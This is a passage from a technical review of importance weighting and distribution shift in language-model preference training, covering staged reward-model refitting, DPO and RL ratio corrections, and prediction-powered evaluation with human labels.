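Most of the experiments replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which both labeled the pairs and evaluated the trained policies. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and answering short chatbot requests. Each figure in the table is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference response from the data set. The 6.9B policy was trained with GRPO, which resembles PPO but has no value function.

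| Task and policy | Starting policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
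| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The three-stage procedure beat PPO or GRPO in every row. The 10.7-point gain in the first row is too large to be chance, since that row averages three seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points for PPO and the staged runs. The other rows come from single runs, so the gains of about three points on the chat task could be noise. Much of the largest gain, 28 points for Pythia 2.8B, comes from a weak baseline, since PPO did worse with this model than with the smaller one. In the 2026 experiments, where Ackermann and colleagues tuned the KL penalty, ordinary GRPO reached 68.5% with a model of the same size.

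The gain doesn't depend on the gold model. When GPT-4.1 nano labeled the pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% with PPO to 62.9% with two stages and 70.4% with three. So the staged procedure works in this setting, at least for summaries, but it changes several things besides the weights.

### How unequal the weights were

In the language-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues combined the two modifications described in the first section, a relative ratio capped at 10 and a power of 0.001. For a pair with density ratio r, the weight is

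[r/(0.9 + 0.1r)]^0.001.

No weight can therefore exceed 10^0.001, or 1.0023. Pairs that have become less likely have no corresponding lower limit, but the power keeps their weights close to 1. A pair whose probability has fallen by 100 nats, a factor of about 10^43, still has a weight of 0.90. Without the relative ratio, a pair whose probability had risen by 100 nats would have a weight of 1.11.

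Suppose the log ratios of the pairs have a standard deviation of 30 nats. After tempering, the weights have a standard deviation of about 3% of their mean, and the ESS is 99.9% of the sample size. The covariance argument from the experiment with five policies then implies that weighting could change the average loss by at most 3% of the loss's standard deviation, so the reward model would be learning from almost the same data as before.

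Responses in the chat task have 106 tokens, so the geometric mean of the token ratios corresponds to a power of 1/106, or about 0.009. Ackermann and colleagues cite the same response length to suggest that a power of 0.001 approximates the geometric mean, but the correct power is nine times larger.

They also tried other powers on the summarization task, with Pythia 1B, two stages and one run for each setting:

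| Power | Relative ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | yes | 74.4% |
| 0.001 | no | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | no | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | no | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | no | 72.2% |
| Ordinary PPO | – | 64.4% |

The win rates show no trend across a thirtyfold increase in the power, and they vary no more than expected from random seeds. If the weights caused the improvement, an increase that large should have a visible effect. With log ratios that vary by 30 nats, a power of 0.03 would reduce the ESS to about 44%, so the weights would no longer be nearly equal. The table has no run with a power of 0, which would make all the weights equal.

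Two other results are consistent with the weights having little effect. The method kept its advantage over PPO when Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of labeled pairs, although a smaller sample should do the most harm when the weights are very unequal. Refitting the reward model more often made the final policy worse, although in theory the model should be refit after every update. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the value function, which is inaccurate for a while after each reset.

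The best evidence for the weights comes from a toy problem studied by Ackermann and colleagues. Each action was a point in a square, the true reward was a surface with many peaks, and the reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too small to represent that surface. With untempered weights, the reward model became more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum after three stages, while ordinary PPO stalled. Shimodaira's result predicts this benefit when the model is badly misspecified. The starting policy also spread its samples over most of the square, so the overlap was much better than it would be for long texts.

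### Moving the reference without reweighting

Ackermann and colleagues tested some of the other changes separately, with one run of each version on the summarization task:

| Version | KL reference | Value function and optimizer | Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | fixed | kept | fixed | 59.6% |
| PPO with reset | fixed | reset | fixed | 60.0% |
| PPO with new reference | moved | kept | fixed | 67.5% |
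| Two stages | moved | reset | reweighted once | 68.6% |
| Three stages | moved | reset | reweighted twice | 71.7% |
| Missing control | moved | reset | refitted with equal weights | not tested |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points that the two-stage method gained over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds. The three-stage method's 4.2-point lead over the version with a new reference is more suggestive, but two single runs with a standard deviation of 2.5 points each would often differ by that much. The comparison is also fair only if both versions moved the reference equally often.

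Ackermann and colleagues improved ordinary PPO by varying the strength of its KL penalty, but its results did not reach the level of the staged method. A weaker penalty was therefore not as effective as moving the reference, although both let the policy move further from its starting point.

The 2026 paper gives stronger evidence that the reference matters. Ackermann and colleagues call the technique "reference resets" and state that it is the same as the new-reference version in the earlier ablation. They used the same summarization task and gold model, kept the reward model fixed, and applied no weights. With Pythia 1B, resets raised GRPO's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, a larger gain than reweighting achieved in the 2025 experiments. The results are not directly comparable, because the later experiments used a different algorithm and a tuned penalty. The later experiments also did not include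 the weighted method as a baseline.

Resets also affected the reward model's accuracy. Within each stage, the fixed reward model's loss on the policy's own responses fell after the policy's score had leveled off. Ackermann and colleagues argue that continued training moves the policy toward regions where small parameter changes have little effect on the score, and that the reward model tends to be more accurate there. Their proof covers continuous actions, not text. Still, the measurements show that a reward model can become more accurate for the current policy without itself changing.

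On a chatbot task, resets did no better overall than an ordinary KL penalty, with win rates of 17.4% against 16.9%, 27.1% against 27.6%, and 49.2% against 52.8% for three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The staged method also gained little on chat in 2025, as expected if most of its effect comes from moving the reference. Summaries by Qwen 2.5 1.5B are an exception, because the staged method raised the win rate from 80.5% to 89.6%, while resets left it at about 82%. The reweighted reward models may have helped there, but each result comes from one run.

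### The control that would settle it

A decisive test would repeat the staged method, including the new references, the resets and the refitted reward models, but with every weight set to 1. This control is needed because refitting can help even without weights. A new reward model makes somewhat different mistakes from the old one, so a policy that has learned to exploit the old mistakes loses part of its advantage. Ackermann and colleagues cite studies in which training with several reward models improved the final policy.

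Running this test with win rates takes a lot of compute time. If results vary by 2.5 points between seeds, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time would take about 11 runs of each version, at nearly 11 hours per run. Starting both versions from the same policy and data would probably reduce the number of runs needed.

Testing the reward models directly would take less compute. A researcher could sample new pairs from the policy at the end of the first stage, label them with the gold model, and compare the accuracy of reward models trained with and without importance weights. With 4,096 pairs and an accuracy near 75%, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Ackermann and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy in the toy problem, but for the language models they report only the quality of the final policy. The comparison should also include several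 powers between 0 and 1, since stronger weights could have an effect even if none is detected at 0.001.

No independent replication of the method seems to have appeared by December 2026. Neither of the two papers reports the ESS or k-hat of its preference pairs, and it is unclear whether any other reward-modeling paper does. Ackermann and colleagues calculated the weights in about ten minutes per stage, and both statistics take seconds to compute once the log ratios are available.

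## How are unstable weights handled in preference optimization and reinforcement learning?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy itself on the comparisons, so the target distribution is the policy's output distribution, which changes with every update while the labeled responses stay the same. The mismatch is milder in reinforcement learning because the policy keeps generating new responses, so the ones it trains on are only slightly outdated.

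### What DPO requires of its data

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out how well the source must cover the target for DPO to find a good policy. They assume that the reference model π_ref wrote the labeled responses. Two conditions limit the density ratio between a policy π and π_ref:

- Global coverage requires π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C for every possible policy and response. One possible policy always writes the reference model's least likely response, so C must be at least one divided by that response's probability. A response of 100 tokens with a probability of 1% each would make C at least 10^200.
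- Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best policy by at most a constant times C√ε, where C is the global coverage limit and ε is the mean squared error of DPO's implied rewards on source responses. Reinforcement learning with a reward model and a KL penalty has a similar guarantee, with a smaller, local coverage limit in place of C.

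An example with three responses shows why weighting the preference pairs isn't enough for DPO. Suppose the reference model writes only A and B, never C, and β is 0.1. DPO's implied reward for a response is β log(π/π_ref), up to a constant. If this value is 0.05 too low for both A and B, each has e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the probability it should have. The other 39% goes to C, which was in none of the comparisons. Because A and B have the same error, the difference between their rewards is still correct, and the DPO loss, which depends only on that difference, is at its minimum. Weighting the pairs doesn't help, because the same difference minimizes the loss at any weight.

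Reinforcement learning avoids the problem because the policy samples its own responses, so the KL penalty also applies to C. Song and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards stay between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, this bound is 40 nats. The largest density ratio is at least exp(KL), so even the local limit could exceed 10^17. The theorem explains why the two methods differ, but it guarantees little about either one when the KL divergence is that large.

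Hybrid preference optimization (HyPO) adds a KL penalty to DPO and calculates it on unlabeled responses that the policy generates during training. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. Accurate importance weighting at 49 nats would need more than 10^21 responses, so the penalty helped where weighting could not have worked.

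### Importance weights inside DPO

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, added importance weights to DPO. Let ρ(y) = π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and let y_c and y_r be the chosen and rejected responses. The loss on a pair is

−w × log σ(β log ρ(y_c) − β log ρ(y_r)), with w = min(ρ(y_c) × ρ(y_r), limit).

The printed formula has a maximum where this one has a minimum, but the accompanying text describes an upper limit. Without the limit, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on newly sampled pairs, provided that the reference model generated the data and gives nonzero probability to every response the policy can produce.

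The weights are also meant to restore DPO's implicit KL penalty. Near the start of training, the DPO loss contains a term proportional to [log ρ(y_c) − log ρ(y_r)]². If the responses are sampled from the current policy, this term pulls the policy toward the reference model as a KL penalty would. On fixed data, it does so only for the kinds of responses in the data.

Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model as the judge. With a weak penalty (β = 0.01), most of the other methods they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined, while weighted DPO kept improving or stayed level. The best limit on w was e (about 2.7), which gave a win rate of about 92%. On Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, weighting raised the win rate from 71.1% to 74.0%. That comparison used 256 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone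 gives each rate a standard error of nearly 3 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, weighted DPO scored 6.3% and ordinary DPO 5.8%, but an unweighted method with a stronger penalty scored 6.9%.

The improvement probably doesn't come from accurate correction. In the summarization runs, weighted DPO stopped at a KL divergence of about 30 nats, where accurate weighting would need around 10^13 responses. The average density ratio also fell during training when it should have stayed at 1, which suggests that the policy had moved toward responses the data lack. The pairs in the data then have small weights, which slows learning. Nguyen and colleagues call this bias "a blessing in disguise" because it stops training before the policy deteriorates.

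These weights correct for the policy's movement since training began, but not for the initial difference between the policy and the source of the data. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so every weight is 1, whoever wrote the responses. UltraFeedback, one of the paper's data sets, contains responses from other models, including GPT-4, and the weights don't correct for the difference between those models and the policy. If people had written the responses, the weights also wouldn't correct for the difference between human and synthetic text.

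### A weight without a source probability

Weighted preference optimization (WPO; Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) computes each pair's weight using only the current policy's probabilities. If we sampled pairs from the policy and kept only those that already have a label in the data, each labeled pair would appear, in the long run, in proportion to π_θ(y_c|x) × π_θ(y_r|x), so WPO uses that product as the pair's weight.

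Zhou and colleagues stabilize the product by replacing each response's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also divide each token's probability by Σ_v π_θ(v)², the average probability of a token sampled at that position, so that prompts on which the model is confident don't get larger weights. They treat the weights as constants when calculating the gradient, because otherwise training could lower the loss by making both responses unlikely.

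Ackermann and colleagues point out that this weight is a valid correction only if the source gives every response the same probability. Suppose one response has a probability of 10% under both source and target, and another has 0.1% under the source and 1% under the target. After correct weighting, the first should count ten times as much as the second. But it already appears a hundred times as often in the data, so multiplying by the target probability makes it count a thousand times as much. They nonetheless found that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments.

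On UltraFeedback, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 20.6% to 24.4% for Mistral 7B and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. These are averages over five seeds with standard deviations of at most 1.4 points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

However, an ablation casts doubt on the explanation that the weights correct for distribution shift, which would require weighting by both responses. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as weighting by the product of both, while weighting by the chosen response alone did worse than plain DPO in most settings. More likely, DPO does harm when it lowers the probability of rejected responses that the policy would rarely generate anyway, and the weights make those updates smaller.

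Adding responses from the model itself and from GPT-4 Turbo had a much larger effect. With these data, even unweighted DPO reached 37.9% for Mistral and 44.2% for Llama 3, although the labeling procedure also changed. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theoretical reason: with large enough batches, each round of training improves the coverage of the data collected in the next round, which can't happen with fixed data. But *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* reports that on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained, were three times as effective as fixed data for Llama 3 and only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr.

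### Ratios in reinforcement learning

Systems that train language models by reinforcement learning usually have a sampler, which generates responses, and a trainer, which updates the policy from their rewards. To save time, the sampler often keeps using old parameters while the trainer updates the policy, so the sampler's policy is the source distribution and the trainer's current policy is the target. Here, token probabilities under both policies are available.

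In GRPO, a common method, the sampler generates a group of responses to each prompt. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

A density ratio applied to a whole response becomes unstable as the response gets longer, while ratios applied to single tokens leave the surrounding text uncorrected. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, normalizes for length by using the geometric mean of each response's token ratios as its weight.

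Methods for handling extreme ratios include clipping, also called truncation, and masking, which discards the token or response. In PPO, "clipping" instead means removing a token's gradient if the ratio has already moved too far in the direction of the update. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient when its ratio is above 1.2, and one with a negative advantage loses it when its ratio is below 0.8. But a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 50 keeps its full weight, so some implementations add a second limit, such as 3, for negative advantages.

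### Four weights

Suppose four responses to one prompt have density ratios of 0.25, 1, 4 and 64. The last has a reward of 0 and the others each have a reward of 1.

| Treatment | Weights | ESS | Weighted average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25, 1, 4, 64 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| Truncation at 8 | 0.25, 1, 4, 8 | 2.2 | 0.40 |
| Masking above 8 | 0.25, 1, 4, 0 | 1.6 | 1.00 |
| Power 0.5 | 0.5, 1, 2, 8 | 1.9 | 0.30 |
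| Power 0.473 | 0.52, 1, 1.93, 7.15 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| Power 0.25 | 0.71, 1, 1.41, 2.83 | 3.1 | 0.52 |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4.0 | 0.75 |

Masking removes the response most typical of the target, so the average moves from near 0 to 1. Truncation and tempering keep that response but move the average toward the unweighted value.

*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the power automatically. For each prompt, it uses the largest power between 0 and 1 that keeps the ESS at or above a set fraction of the group size. If the fraction is one half, these four responses need an ESS of at least 2. The search first tries a power of 0.5, which gives an ESS of 1.91 and fails. It then tries 0.25, which gives 3.08 and passes, and keeps halving the interval until it reaches 0.473. A solution always exists, because a power of 0 makes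 the weights equal and the ESS then equals the group size.

Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues show that the tempered weights, once normalized, are exact density ratios for an intermediate policy proportional to π_θ^α × π_s^(1−α), where α is the exponent and π_s is the sampler's policy. Each prompt therefore has its own target, and the correction is weakest for prompts with the most uneven weights. The exponent is more informative than the ESS after tempering, which meets the requirement by construction. An exponent near 0 means that the method has discarded most of the correction.

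In a test on math problems, the sampler was 32 updates behind the trainer. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks over three seeds. GEPO divides each response's probability by a group average, and M2PO masks tokens with extreme ratios.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.2% | 12.6% |
| GSPO | 39.0% | 16.1% |
| GEPO | 36.2% | 16.2% |
| M2PO | 42.3% | 15.6% |
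| TETPO | 44.4% | 18.5% |

TETPO's lead is several times the standard deviation between seeds, which was at most 0.9 points for these averages. But its weights still pass through PPO's clipping rule, which can undo the tempering. In the four-weight example, the tempered weights, rescaled to average 1, are 0.20, 0.38, 0.73 and 2.70. If only the last response had a positive advantage, a clipping limit of 0.2 would stop the whole group from affecting the policy, because the last weight is above 1.2 and the other three are below 0.8.

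### Smaller steps when the ESS falls

*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents Variance Controlled Policy Optimization (VCPO), which lowers the learning rate instead of changing the exponent. The paper reports a run with Qwen2.5 7B on competition math, with a sampler ten updates behind and response weights truncated at 8. The ESS collapsed first, then the KL divergence between sampler and trainer jumped, and accuracy fell sharply. This happened even though truncating at 8 delayed collapse longer than any other truncation or masking rule tested.

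For stochastic training with optimizers such as Adam, a common rule makes the learning rate proportional to the square root of the batch size. VCPO applies this rule to the ESS:

learning rate = usual rate × √(current ESS fraction / ESS fraction with fresh samples).

If the fraction is 1 with fresh samples and the current ESS is 4 out of 64, the learning rate falls to a quarter of its usual value. VCPO also subtracts a baseline b from every reward, chosen to minimize the variance of the gradient:

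b = Σ w_i² g_i² R_i / Σ w_i² g_i²,

where R_i is the reward and g_i is the size of the response's gradient. In the four-weight example, with truncation at 8 and equal gradients, the baseline is 0.21 instead of the ordinary average of 0.75. This reduces the influence of the heaviest response from 8 × (0 − 0.75) = −6 to about −1.7.

In a long task with tool use and a sampler two updates behind, VCPO matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105. Smaller steps reduce the damage from noisy weights and slow the drift that makes the weights uneven, but they don't correct bias from truncation.

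### When the trainer leaves the sampler behind

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, October 2026) separates two causes of mismatch. One is numerical, because two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. When the sampler stored its parameters at low precision, the difference stayed near 0.02 nats per token but added up to 8.9 nats on long responses, a factor of about 7,000 in probability. The other is lag, which grows as the trainer updates its parameters.

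They trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and kept the sampler at its initial parameters for all 40 steps. They measured error as the trained model's KL divergence from a model trained on fresh samples, divided by the divergence between two independent runs with fresh samples. A value of 1 is the difference expected from run-to-run noise alone.

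On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size (ESS) fraction of the token ratios fell below one half at step 11, when the average lag was 0.15 nats per token. The error of truncated importance weighting rose above the noise floor at the same step and reached 152 times the floor by step 30. If the log ratios were normally distributed, the ESS fraction would be e^(−2 × lag) and would not reach one half until the lag was 0.35 nats, three steps later. It fell sooner because the real ratios had a heavier tail. On the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the lag stayed below 0.3 nats through step 40, and the error reached only 4.5 times the floor.

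These ESS values are for single tokens. At 0.15 nats per token, a 100-token response has a lag of 15 nats, so response-level weights would have failed much earlier.

Li and colleagues then used the crossing as a trigger. Their discrepancy-lag correction (DLC) subtracts the average effect of the numerical mismatch, clips the lag ratio, and copies the trainer's parameters to the sampler when the ESS falls below one half. The results for the larger model at step 40 are averages over three runs:

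| Training | Error, multiple of noise floor | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | – | 33.4% |
| Fresh samples | 1.0 | 57.6% |
| Truncated importance weights | 115 | 0.5% |
| The same, with copying at the threshold | 2.6 | 36.6% |
| DLC | 0.6 | 51.9% |

DLC copied the parameters only once per run. Without copying, two of its three runs fell below the initial model's accuracy, although their KL divergence on text from the sampler looked normal. The problem appeared only in text that the trained models wrote. When these runs collapsed, about 90% of the divergence in that text came from tokens to which the initial model gave a probability below 0.1%. Checking the source text did not reveal the failure, just as checking a source of stories would not reveal a problem with poems.

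The threshold of one half worked here, but the experiments did not compare it with other values. The ranking of methods depends on the setup. With an 8-billion-parameter model and one run per method, M2PO ended at 0% accuracy and VCPO at 42.6%, while plain truncated weighting reached 51.0% and DLC 49.6%. M2PO was second best in the test by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, which used Qwen3 1.7B.

### Are the ratios necessary?

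A result from November 2026 suggests that the correction itself may matter little. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, note that the PPO gradient for a token is a product:

(0 or 1, from clipping) × advantage × ratio × gradient of the log probability.

They trained Qwen2.5 3B on Countdown with two updates per batch of samples. Replacing the ratio with 1 while keeping the clipping had almost no effect on stability. Removing only the clipping made GRPO unstable, but Dr. GRPO, a variant with smaller updates, stayed stable without it for the 300 steps they ran.

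LGPO drops the ratio altogether and instead ignores responses whose average token log probability under the current policy is above −0.15, a geometric mean probability of about 86%. The reasoning is that a given change in the probability of a nearly certain token alters the policy more, in KL terms, than the same change in a moderately likely one. With the 3B model, LGPO averaged 26.0% on math benchmarks, compared with 25.5% for GRPO, and training took about 18% less time. LGPO also remained stable with one update per batch, where GRPO collapsed. All ratios are exactly 1 in that setting, so ratio-based clipping never takes effect.

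*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao et al., 2026) also replaces the ratio r, here with the bounded function σ(k(r − 1)). A token's influence on the gradient is then kσ(1 − σ)r, which shrinks when r is far from 1 in either direction. With k = 5, a token with a ratio of 2 has about a twentieth of the influence of one with a ratio of 1. With a reward model trained on human preferences, the paper reports 14.8% higher reward than PPO and 16% lower KL divergence from the reference. The reward figure is hard to interpret because preference scores have no natural zero, so adding a constant to every score would change the percentage.

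Zhang and colleagues' result is less surprising given how small the drift was. With two updates per batch, half the data have ratios of exactly 1, and clipping limits the influence of many tokens whose ratios have moved by more than 20%. Li and colleagues tested a much larger drift, with a sampler up to 40 updates behind. Their 0.6B model reached 0.2% accuracy without correction, 20.9% with truncated ratios, and 32.0% when they also subtracted the average drift. So the ratio is unnecessary when something else keeps the policy close to its data, useful over a middle range of drift, and no longer helpful once the ESS collapses. That middle range may depend on the model, since in the single 8B run, subtracting the average drift alone reached 51.4%, about the same as truncated ratios.

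### What carries over to preference data

Preference data usually lie beyond this middle range. In Song and colleagues' experiments, DPO moved a 1.4-billion-parameter model 45 nats from its reference on summaries of at most 53 tokens. That is at least 0.85 nats per token, more than five times the lag at which token weights failed for Li and colleagues. The gap between human-written and synthetic text can be large even before training.

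Developers often lack the source probability too, and would then have to estimate the ratios in TETPO, VCPO or DLC with a classifier. WPO and LGPO are easy to apply because they need only the current policy's probabilities. But they limit the influence of some examples and don't estimate an average over the target.

Copying new parameters to the sampler prevented collapse in DLC. For a fixed archive of human comparisons, the closest option is to collect labels on new responses. Lowering the learning rate is less useful for a reward model with a fixed source and target, because the effective sample size (ESS) won't recover later in training. Smaller steps would average out some noise between batches, but they would not add examples from parts of the target distribution that the archive barely covers.

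Choosing an exponent from the ESS transfers more easily, but TETPO normalizes the weights within a group of responses to the same prompt. Most preference data sets have one pair per prompt, so each group would have a single weight, its ESS would always be 100%, and the exponent would always be 1. A developer would instead have to choose one exponent for the whole data set. Prompts on which the policy has changed a lot would then lose influence relative to the others, because their tempered ratios average well below 1.

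The exponent may also be very small. If the pairs' log ratios are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30 nats, as in the earlier calculation for reweighted reward models, an ESS of one half requires an exponent of √(ln 2)/30, or about 0.028. A pair that is a million times as likely under the target as under the source would then get a weight of only 1.5.

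## What can replace reweighting where the data have no coverage?

Source labels cannot show what people think of a kind of response that the source lacks. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. Two candidate reward models agree on the common responses, but one assigns rewards of 1 and 0 to two rare responses, while the other assigns them 0 and 1. If the labeled comparisons contain neither rare response, both models fit the data equally well, and no weighting can distinguish them. Any remedy therefore has to add labels, add an assumption about the missing responses, or give up part of the target, as trimming and overlap weights do.

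### Labels for the uncovered part

Suppose a developer wants a new model's win rate against fixed reference answers, with people as the judges. Reweighting the old comparisons gives a win rate of 60% on the 70% of responses they cover. The other 30% resemble nothing in the old data. If u is the uncovered share, then

overall win rate = (1 − u) × covered win rate + u × uncovered win rate.

A small labeling budget is best spent on the second term. With 100 labels on a random sample of uncovered responses, the 95% margin of error for that part is at most 10 points, which adds only 3 points of uncertainty to the overall rate. Spreading the same labels over the whole target and discarding the old data would give the overall rate a margin of about 10 points. Labeling only uncovered responses relies on the reweighted 60%, though, so it is worth keeping some labels to check that figure.

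The developer should fix the rule that separates covered from uncovered responses before seeing any labels, and then sample at random. To learn more about a rare kind of response, the developer can oversample it and correct for this with inverse probability weights. These weights are exact because the developer sets the selection probabilities, whereas a density ratio usually has to be estimated. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) derives how to divide a budget between a cheap model rater and human raters, with the largest savings when examples vary a lot in difficulty. If earlier labels influence which examples are chosen next, the confidence intervals must account for that. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods that combine human and model judgments assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier answers,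 although some recent ones don't make this assumption.

### A few human labels and many model judgments

A language model can judge thousands of responses cheaply, but its judgments may be biased. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small human-labeled sample to measure the bias and subtract it. Let f be the model judge's verdict on a pair (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and Y the human verdict. With N pairs that only the judge has seen and n pairs that people have also labeled, the estimate is

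(1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y),

and its 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(σ²_(f−Y)/n + σ²_f/N), where each σ² is the variance of the quantity in its subscript. The residual audit in the Chatbot Arena experiment tested whether the average of f − Y was zero. Here the analyst subtracts that average whatever it is.

Suppose the judge gives the new model a win rate of 66% on 10,000 target pairs, and people label another 200 pairs. On those 200, the judge picks the new model 140 times and people pick it 120 times, and the judge and people disagree on 40 pairs.

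| Method | Estimated win rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 66.0% | 0.9 points |
| All labels pooled | 65.9% | 0.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 60.0% | 6.8 points |
| Prediction-powered | 56.0% | 6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered, tuned | 57.6% | 5.6 points |

The first two margins are misleading because they ignore the judge's bias. The prediction-powered estimate is 66 − (70 − 60) = 56%. It is below the human rate of 60% because the judge's verdicts suggest that the 200 labeled pairs were slightly easier wins than the rest.

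The last row uses *PPI++* (2023), which multiplies the judge's contribution by a factor λ. Setting λ to 0 leaves only the human labels, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. When N is much larger than n, the best λ reduces the variance to 1 − ρ² times that of human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. In the example, λ is about 0.6, and the 200 human labels give about the same variance as 300 would without the judge.

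Tuning matters because judges often agree with people only moderately. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes 5,360 human comparisons. GPT-4-1106-Preview won 76% of them, and GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, agreed with 68.34% of the human verdicts. If every comparison was a win or a loss, the variance of f − Y is at least 0.317 × 0.683 = 0.216, while the variance of the human verdicts is only 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182. Without tuning, adding this judge would make the estimate less precise.

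Even a good judge only partly reduces the need for human labels. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that debiasing can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates. In tests outside language modeling, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 labels instead of 449 to reach a conclusion about spiral galaxies, and 764 instead of 900 to reach one about gene expression.

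The basic method requires the labeled and unlabeled examples to come from the same distribution. Human labels on stories cannot correct a judge's bias on poems, so people still have to label responses of the uncovered kinds.

The same subtraction works for a training loss. Li, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Source Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average loss with model labels and add the average of

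loss(human label) − loss(model label)

over the human-labeled examples. If the model-labeled texts come from a different distribution, their method needs density ratios again. A developer can avoid this by having the target model write those texts.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) applies this kind of correction to DPO and warns that mixing a few human labels into many AI labels does not generally remove the bias. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a debiased method for image generators was competitive with fully human-labeled DPO and needed far fewer human labels. Its advantage over training on uncorrected synthetic labels was largest when those labels disagreed most with people.

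### Predictions with a weighted correction

Without target labels, a developer can train a model μ(x) on source data to predict the outcome and average its predictions over fresh target responses. Doubly robust estimation adds a weighted correction for the model's errors on the source:

(1/n_t) Σ_target μ(x) + (1/n_s) Σ_source ŵ × (Y − μ(x)).

Let m(x) be the true average outcome and w the true density ratio. If the source supports the target, the bias is

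E_s[(ŵ − w) × (m − μ)].

Where the source data cover the target, a doubly robust estimate has zero bias if either the weights or the predictions are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is a product of two small errors. If a share u of the target is uncovered, the bias has a second term, equal to u times the average prediction error in the uncovered part. Changing the weights cannot reduce this term because there are no source examples there whose residuals could correct the predictions.

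The true average loss over the four kinds of response from the first section is 0.35. Suppose μ predicts the correct loss for casual replies and plain explanations, but predicts 0.3 for both polished essays, whose true loss is 0.4, and outlines, whose true loss is 0.5. The predictions average 0.258. The weighted term adds 0.052, which fully corrects the error on essays and brings the estimate to 0.310. The remaining error of 0.04 comes entirely from the outlines.

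The correction is also noisy, because its variance is roughly E_s[w² × (Y − μ)²]/n_s. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correction's standard error is 0.023 with 1,000 source responses, compared with 0.006 if every weight were 1. If the prediction for essays had been right, the weighted term would have added about the same noise without correcting anything.

In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025, published at ICLR 2026), Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues tested the method on ratings of chatbot responses. They prompted a language model to rate each response as a person with given characteristics might, and used this rating as an input to μ. They also estimated the weight directly, by minimizing E_s[β²] − 2E_t[β] over weight functions β (this form assumes every rater responds). The minimum is at the density ratio p_t(x)/p_s(x), where the derivative with respect to β(x),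 2p_s(x)β(x) − 2p_t(x), is zero.

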